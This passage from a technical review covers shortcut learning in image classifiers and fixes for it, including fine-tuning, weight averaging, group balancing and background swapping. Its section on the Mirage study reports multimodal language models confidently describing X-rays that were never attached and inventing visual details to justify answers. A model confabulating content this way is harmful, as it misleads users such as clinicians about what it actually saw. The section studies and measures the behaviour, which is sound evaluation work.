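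Stojnić and colleagues then tried to make an existing encoder less sensitive to JPEG compression. They added one linear layer after the encoder and trained it against a second classifier, which learned to predict the compression from the layer's output. They trained the layer to keep that classifier at chance accuracy, push apart images with the same compression and keep its output close to the original representation.

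The next table compares this layer with augmentation for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet. Accuracy means nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet.

| | Neither | Augmentation | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Probe for compression (chance 17%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Distraction by compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
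| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

With both methods, a probe could still predict compression better than chance, but compression hardly affected classification. Although the added layer was trained only on compression, it also made the classifier less sensitive to resizing and camera processing. In the watermark and background experiments, by contrast, suppressing one shortcut often strengthened another. The results probably differ because compression, resizing and camera processing all leave traces in the same fine detail.

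The paper's abstract describes the mitigation as not sacrificing performance, but this network's performance fell by up to 1.7 points, which may be acceptable. For the larger pretrained encoders, the added layer maintained or slightly improved accuracy.

With augmentation, the ResNet-50's accuracy also rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R and from 26.4% to 30.0% on ImageNet Sketch. Training on blurred and greyscale pictures removes camera traces, but it also weakens texture bias and makes photographs look more like black-and-white sketches, so any of these effects could explain the gains. The added layer gives a cleaner comparison because it is trained without blurred or greyscale pictures. It helped many of the more sensitive encoders on these tests but sometimes made DINOv2 worse.

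Removing the traces is not always desirable. The networks trained with a strong link between compression and class were better at telling generated images from photographs, a task that may require fine pixel-level detail.

### Answering questions without the image

Multimodal language models receive text with the image, so they may be able to take another shortcut and answer from the text and their prior knowledge alone. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested this by removing the images.

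They first asked 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" with no picture attached. All the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without expressing doubt in more than 60% of cases on average. The models reported that the image was missing more often when used through the ordinary chat interfaces. Describing a missing image is a serious fault if an X-ray fails to upload, but it does not show that a model ignores X-rays that do arrive.

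The researchers then ran established benchmarks with and without the images. The table gives both accuracies. The ones without images are calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-5.1, without / with | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with | Gemini 3 Pro, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9% / 76.0% | 49.6% / 68.0% | 44.6% / 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9% / 65.5% | 49.2% / 65.9% | 37.9% / 77.8% |
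| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20% | 43.8% / 61.5% | 44.9% / 63.5% | 32.1% / 68.8% |

Asadi and colleagues summarise such results by dividing a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them, and report average ratios of 70 to 80% for four models on six benchmarks. Lucky guesses raise this ratio. On a yes-or-no test, a model that guessed at random without the image and was always right with it would have a ratio of 50%. Subtracting the 20% expected by chance from both accuracies on MicroVQA lowers the ratio from 71% to 57% for GPT-5.1 and from 47% to 25% for Gemini 3 Pro.

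The paper also claims that every model's accuracy without images exceeded what the images added. According to the counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on two of the three benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro was less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro without images and more accurate with them, so the newer model gained more from the images.

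Much of the text nevertheless contains enough information to answer the question. Asadi and colleagues confirmed this by training a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed all the multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is unfair to the radiologists, because only the small model had trained on this benchmark. But it shows that the dataset contains other cues to the answer, as in the experiment where researchers covered skin lesions with black boxes. The result doesn't show which cues the larger models use when they have the image.

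Asking a model to guess can miss some of these cues. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than with the ordinary prompt. They infer that the model has two ways of operating, one of which uses hidden patterns in the questions. That is possible, but they compared the two prompts on only one model, and the extra instruction could have changed its answers for other reasons. A tester should use the ordinary prompt when checking whether a question needs its image.

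### Testing whether the image changes the answer

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a cleaning method that removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark. Many of these could have been removed because of lucky guesses rather than because the text gives away the answer. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of questions with five options and 58% of questions with four.

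The cleaning removed every question that the models answered correctly without the image, so a model that gave the same answers with and without the image would score zero on the rest. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% with the images and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. Both models must therefore have used the images for many of these questions.

On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% and the two Gemini models scored 22 to 23%, close to the 20% expected by chance. The text may still have led GPT-5.1 to the wrong answers even when it had the image, or the remaining microscope images may be too hard for the models. The scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and Asadi and colleagues advise against treating the cleaned scores as absolute measures.

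A cue conflict would give more direct evidence. The tester can keep the question about an X-ray but swap in an X-ray from another patient for whom a different answer is correct. If the model gives the same answer, and it can detect the finding in other tests, the answer probably came from the text or prior knowledge.

The same approach works for counting. A tester can show the model a picture of a dog with five legs and ask how many it has. If the model answers "four", it may be relying on what it learned about dogs, or it may have miscounted. To find out which, the tester should also ask it to count five similar shapes on an unfamiliar object. If it counts those correctly but still answers "four" for the dog, it is probably relying on what it learned about dogs instead of the picture.

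The models' explanations can't replace these tests. When given no image, the models still described visual details that supported their answers, and Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those of real images. The newest models in their study date from late 2025, so these rates aren't reliable estimates for later models.

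## Adapting a pretrained model without reintroducing shortcuts

Most practitioners adapt a pretrained model to a narrower task, such as recognising tumours in slides from one hospital. Training on that hospital's slides makes the model more accurate there, but it can damage general features from pretraining and teach the model spurious features of the new dataset. A method that protects the pretrained features may not stop the model from learning the spurious ones.

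Using the model without training it on the task doesn't necessarily avoid shortcuts either. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested three models zero-shot on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM 3 and 70.6% for the multimodal language model Qwen3-VL-Thinking, despite an instruction to the language model to ignore the background. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the biased training set reached 74.9%. Some of the zero-shot errors may come from the unusual label "waterbird", since CLIP was right on only 60.0% of all test images.

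### How fine-tuning distorts features

To adapt an encoder to new classes, practitioners usually add a new output layer, or head, with random weights. They train the head either alone (linear probing) or together with the encoder (fine-tuning). Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared these methods on ten distribution shifts. They also tried linear probing first and then fine-tuning the whole model.

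| Test | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution (ID), average of six datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD), average of ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet: trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Living-17: trained on some kinds of an animal, tested on others | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
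| CIFAR-10: tested on its remake | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |

The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD tests. The exceptions were the remakes of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the training data. The probe's average lead was 6.9 points, or 5.0 without DomainNet.

A small example shows how fine-tuning can spoil good features. Suppose that each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that the correct output is their sum. The encoder computes one feature and the head multiplies it by v:

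output = v · (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Pretraining has already found the ideal encoder, b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the new task's training data, x₂ is always 0.

1. A linear probe leaves b₁ and b₂ alone and learns v = 1, which is correct for every input.
2. Fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together. It can't change b₂, because x₂ = 0 makes the gradient for b₂ zero.
3. With very small steps, training keeps b₁² − v² at its starting value of 1 and stops when v · b₁ = 1. This gives b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79.
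4. The model now fits all the training data, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. If the head had started at v = 2, the output would be 1.82.

Fine-tuning has changed the encoder's features for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, and the head fits only the changed features. If fine-tuning starts from the probe's head, v = 1, the training error is already zero, so the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. Throughout training, the error on unfamiliar inputs has a lower bound that depends on how far the initial head is from the right one. Their proof that starting from a probed head prevents this error assumes perfect pretrained features.

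The experiments fit this explanation reasonably well. If fine-tuning had merely overfitted, stopping it earlier should have helped. But even when the researchers used the OOD test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probe. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images an average of 0.0188 and those of OOD images 0.0167. ID features moved more, as predicted, but the difference is much smaller than in the example, where features in the unfamiliar direction did not move at all. Probing before fine-tuning reduced both distances to about 6% of those values.

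Training a probe before fine-tuning has few drawbacks. It takes about as much computing time as ordinary fine-tuning, because training a probe takes little computation. But on satellite images from North America, it gave an in-distribution accuracy of 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also did better out of distribution than a probe alone when the pretrained features were poor.

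### Averaging the weights before and after

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a remedy called WiSE-FT that practitioners can apply after fine-tuning. Let θ₀ be the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the same model after fine-tuning. The new model uses

θ = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

where α lies between 0 and 1. Each weight is thus an average of its old and new values, and the result is a single network that runs no slower than before. The table gives results for a large CLIP model. Its last column applies the two-model line from the comparison at equal accuracy.

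| Model | ImageNet | Average of five OOD sets | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 73.4% | 70.5% | 6.0 points |
| Linear probe | 85.2% | 72.6% | 75.8% | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% | 0.2 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% | 79.5% | 2.1 |

The averaged model recovered only about a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, but it is more useful than the zero-shot model because it was the most accurate on both ImageNet and the OOD sets.

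If only the head has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tended to be more confident on OOD images and the probe more confident on ImageNet, so the better model often determined the answer. This reasoning doesn't apply exactly when the whole network has changed. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random initialisations gives chance accuracy. Averaging probably works after fine-tuning because the weights stay close to their starting point, but Wortsman and colleagues leave the full explanation open.

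Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but OOD accuracies up to 8 points apart, so a practitioner with only ImageNet data could not have known which to choose. An α of 0.5 was close to the best value in most experiments, and trying other values requires no retraining.

WiSE-FT needs a model that can classify before fine-tuning, which rules out encoders like DINOv2. For such an encoder, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) averages the linear-probe model with the model fine-tuned from that probe.

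### When the task's own data are biased

Both methods preserve what the model learned in pretraining. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) argues that this helps when a model must extrapolate beyond the task's training data, but not when those data are biased. The paper calls a shift "in-support" if every test image could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and "out-of-support" if some could not. A change in how often cows stand on grass is in-support as long as the training set has some cows on sand. Night photographs are out-of-support if all the training photographs were taken in daylight.

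Their argument starts from a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. If the loss has a minimum and the training inputs don't vary in every direction, the final weights are

ŵ = w* + (the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the training inputs)

where w* depends only on the training data. Suppose that a cow classifier has weights for shape, grass and darkness, and that no training photograph is dark. Let shape be right 90% of the time and grass 95%, as in the earlier example with two imperfect cues. Training then ends with weights of 2.20 for shape and 2.94 for grass, whatever the starting point. Pretraining may have set the weight on grass to zero, but the biased data will restore it. The weight on darkness never changes, so a good starting value survives.

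Deep networks need not behave like this, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues made four altered versions of ImageNet:

- In an in-support colour test, half the training images had a tint specific to their class and the rest a random tint. All the test images had random tints.
- In an in-support frequency test, some classes were rare in training and common in testing.
- In an out-of-support colour test, only the test images had a tint.
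- In an out-of-support flip test, the test images were upside down.

One study fine-tuned CLIP and another pretrained transformer in several ways, including linear probing before full fine-tuning. Effective robustness was close to zero on both in-support tests and substantial on both out-of-support tests. Probing first, which helped greatly against feature distortion, therefore did not protect the models from a biased dataset.

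However, pretraining did increase effective robustness when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. The researchers suggest that images with random tints were then so rare that they were almost new to the model, and that a pretrained model generalises better from a few examples. Pretraining may therefore help somewhat with very strong biases, such as those in Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the cues match the label 95% of the time.

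For natural images, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish ImageNet photographs from those in another test set, and used its probabilities to estimate whether each test image could have come from ImageNet (in-support) or not (out-of-support). Across 55 fine-tuned models, effective robustness was much higher on the out-of-support parts of ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R than on the in-support parts. The in-support parts were small, and only 162 of about 51,000 sketches were in-support. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was low even on images labelled out-of-support, and no model exceeded 1.80 points. The researchers suspect that those images are harder rather than a new kind of image.

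"Extrapolation" here means going beyond the task's training data. The pretraining data may well have contained sketches, so these results are consistent with the finding that CLIP's advantage on renditions comes mostly from similar images in its training data.

The theorem also assumes that fine-tuning runs to convergence, so it doesn't apply to averaged weights. In the cow example, if the zero-shot model gave shape a weight of 2.20 and grass zero, averaging with α = 0.5 would leave shape at 2.20 and reduce grass to 1.47, so the answer would depend mainly on shape. Averaging only works this way if the zero-shot model doesn't share the bias, and the shifts that Wortsman and colleagues tested don't isolate such a case.

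### Mammograms from ten datasets

Medical images are a demanding test because they differ in many ways between hospitals. For *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models across Datasets in Breast Mammography*, Germani, Selin-Türk and colleagues collected ten datasets from countries including the United States, China, Egypt and Lebanon. They froze five pretrained encoders and trained linear probes to classify breasts as healthy, benign or malignant, using the seven datasets with diagnosis labels. The table gives the average weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. "Pooled" means a single probe trained on all seven datasets together.

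| Encoder | Pretraining images | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on other datasets | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MammoCLIP | 25,355 mammograms | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| GLORIA | 200,000 X-rays | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| MedCLIP | 500,000 X-rays | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 400 million web images with text | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million images | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The encoders were frozen, so feature distortion can't explain the drop in performance on other datasets. The probes must have learned rules that fitted only one dataset. MammoCLIP's representations also formed tight clusters by dataset, so a probe could easily have used traces of an image's source. But part of the drop occurred simply because the datasets contain different diagnoses. The Iraqi dataset, for example, has no benign cases, so a probe trained on it could not learn that class.

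Pooling raised the scores, but the higher scores do not show that the classifier can transfer to a new hospital. The pooled probe's test images came from the same seven datasets as its training images, so this was an in-distribution test. A better test would be to train on six of the datasets and test on the seventh.

Pretraining on mammograms gave the best results on familiar datasets, but on other datasets MammoCLIP scored no higher than DINOv2, which learned mainly from ordinary photographs. The comparison can't show which encoder is more prone to a particular shortcut, because the datasets differ in many ways. To find out, a tester could add the same artificial mark to most of the malignant training images, train a probe on each encoder, and reverse the association in the test images.

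Germani and colleagues also tried to make the pooled classifier fairer across datasets. One method, group DRO with each dataset as a group, raised MammoCLIP's score for breast density from 0.59 to 0.66 and halved the spread between datasets, but lowered the score for diagnosis from 0.65 to 0.57. Training the features to make their source harder to predict lowered the diagnosis score further, to 0.54. When the diagnosis is associated with the source, removing information about the source can also remove information about the diagnosis. This was much less of a problem with the earlier method for hiding compression traces.

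### Balancing the groups

The most direct repair for a biased dataset is to make every combination of class and spurious feature equally common. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measure the bias to remove as the largest value of

P(spurious feature | class) / P(spurious feature)

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds but 26% of all birds appear against a water background, so the bias level is 0.95/0.26 = 3.7, compared with 1 in a balanced set.

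One way to balance the groups is to discard images until every group is as small as the smallest, which would leave 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Another is to keep every image and give those from rare groups more weight, so that a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. But a network that can memorise the 56 images of waterbirds on land may still learn little from them.

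Either way, balancing needs a label for the spurious feature on every training image. Without these labels, one might look for exceptions to the spurious correlation among the images that are difficult for a model. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested several measures of difficulty on ten datasets. Scores based on how a model learned each image often helped to find exceptions, but scores based on an encoder's representations were almost useless on the more realistic datasets. Even when selecting difficult images reduced the bias level, it did not reliably make the trained classifier more robust. Keeping only easy images can remove the rare groups altogether.

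### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson's deep feature reweighting needs fewer labels, because only a separate validation set has to be labelled for the spurious feature. As Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe it, the method trains a model in the usual way and then freezes everything but the last layer. It retrains that layer on several group-balanced samples from the validation set and averages the results.

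Roder and Schweighofer compared this method with others on Waterbirds, using pretrained ResNet-50 models. They then repeated the comparison after removing all training images of birds on unusual backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The two results for background swapping, their own method, are calculated from the margins they report over the next-best methods.

| Method | Extra labels | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
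|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | None | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | Background of every training image | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | Background of every image in a separate set | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | Position of the bird in 287 images | above 92.7% | 92.2% |

Last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy by almost 16 points and overall accuracy slightly. When the data contained no exceptions to the shortcut correlation, it did worse than standard fine-tuning. This is expected, because balancing can't break such a correlation, and a retrained last layer will again use whatever separates the classes most easily. The last layer also can't restore the core feature if the earlier layers no longer represent it, as can happen after long training on biased data.

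Last-layer retraining and pretraining appear to correct different mistakes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined them on satellite images, where the classifier had to be accurate in later years and in every region. Each method alone increased effective robustness, and the two together increased it most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that each had corrected alone.

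### Creating the missing examples

When a dataset has no exceptions, a practitioner can collect or create them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this for hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They used an image editor to change hair from blond to dark or the reverse, and kept each original with its edited copy. In the resulting set, a person's sex, age and hairstyle do not predict hair colour. The editor also tended to change skin tone and eye colour, so the researchers kept only its changes to the hair.

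Fine-tuning CLIP on just 64 of these images, all of women, gave high accuracy and high effective robustness. Fine-tuning it on the whole biased dataset gave almost no effective robustness. A narrow classifier trained on the edited images also became robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy. This supports the idea that pretraining supplies the variety while the small dataset removes the bias. However, the figure of 64 somewhat understates the data needed, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging over 32 such sets from a pool of 16,000 images.

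Background swapping automates the process for a whole training set:

1. A person marks which patches of a few hundred images contain the object.
2. A small network learns from these to find the object in every training image.
3. Another network fills the hole that the object leaves in its background.
4. During training, a program pastes each object onto a background from a randomly chosen class, after shifting, rotating and resizing it.

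Background swapping does not need background labels, because the class predicts the background well when the two are strongly correlated. Carefully filling the holes left by cut-out birds made little difference. When no training image broke the correlation, background swapping beat the next-best method by 13.1 points, even though that method had a correct outline of every training bird.

Waterbirds is a favourable test for background swapping, because its makers created the bias by pasting birds onto backgrounds and swapping reverses that step. Roder and Schweighofer also report consistent gains on other datasets with misleading backgrounds. But swapping backgrounds does not remove a watermark on the object or a camera trace that covers the whole image. It also destroys useful evidence, such as the habitat of a fungus.

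### Several shortcuts and faulty edits

A real dataset usually has more shortcuts than its owner knows about. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, works out what happens when edits cover only some of them. In a simple linear model, each cue contributes its log-odds, and an edit that randomises a shortcut removes its contribution. For an image whose core feature is intact, the classifier is right if

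core + (uncovered shortcuts that point to the right class) − (uncovered shortcuts that point to the wrong class) > 0

Suppressing one shortcut can make a classifier more sensitive to another. For example, a classifier might combine a core cue that is 90% reliable with two shortcuts, a background and an object, that are each 95% reliable. Their log-odds are 2.2, 2.9 and 2.9. If only the object is misleading, the total is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, and the classifier is right. After edits randomise the background, it no longer cancels out the misleading object, so the total is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier is wrong.

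The total for images where both shortcuts mislead still rises, from −3.69 to −0.75. In this model, worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as edits cover more shortcuts. Edits don't always need to cover every shortcut. If the core cue were 98% reliable, its log-odds would be 3.89, enough to outweigh one remaining shortcut.

Automatic edits bring another risk. An editor that replaces the background may also alter the bird, so that the image no longer matches its label, and the program that checks the edits may accept it anyway. Let p be the reliability of the core cue and R the summed log-odds of the uncovered shortcuts. The share of such faulty edits must stay below

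(p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1), where σ(R) = 1/(1 + exp(−R))

With p = 0.98 and one uncovered shortcut that is 95% reliable, the limit is (0.98 − 0.95)/0.96, or about 3%. With every shortcut covered, it rises to 50%. If the cues in the training data have no exceptions, a single faulty edit can ruin the classifier. In one simulation with 1,000 examples, worst-group accuracy fell to zero once the classifier had fitted the faulty example. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, restored some tolerance to faulty edits.

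Alavi turns this theory into a procedure called PEEL. It proposes edits, measures how much each one changes the model's output, has people check a sample of the accepted edits, and retrains on the edits that matter. One version proposes edits by looking for what the model's mistakes have in common, and needs no labels for spurious features.

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this version beat methods that use group labels when it could choose from a library that already contained the right edits. When it had to generate the edits itself, it improved on standard training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. The second result is a better guide for practitioners, who will not have such a library.

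### Choosing a method

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. **Set aside test images before adapting anything.** They should include images from a source that supplies no training data, and enough exceptions to each suspected shortcut to measure every group.
2. **Test the simplest versions.** Measure the zero-shot model, if there is one, and a linear probe. If the probe is accurate enough on all the tests, there is no reason to fine-tune.
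3. **If the probe's ID accuracy is too low, fine-tune from the probe or zero-shot head.** Then average the weights with α = 0.5 and keep the average if it does better on validation images from another source.
4. **Find out which images still cause errors.** If they show conditions that the task's training data lack, such as night scenes, try an encoder with broader pretraining or add images of those conditions. If they show familiar conditions in unusual combinations, the training data are probably biased, and a larger encoder is unlikely to fix that.
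5. **Choose a repair for the bias according to the available examples.** With labelled exceptions, retrain the last layer first, because it is cheap. If that fails, balance the groups and retrain the whole network. Without exceptions, collect some or create them by editing, and have a person check a sample of the edits.
6. **Repeat every test, including those for shortcuts that the repair did not target.** If one of them has become worse, treat both shortcuts together, and keep a final set of images that played no part in any of these choices.
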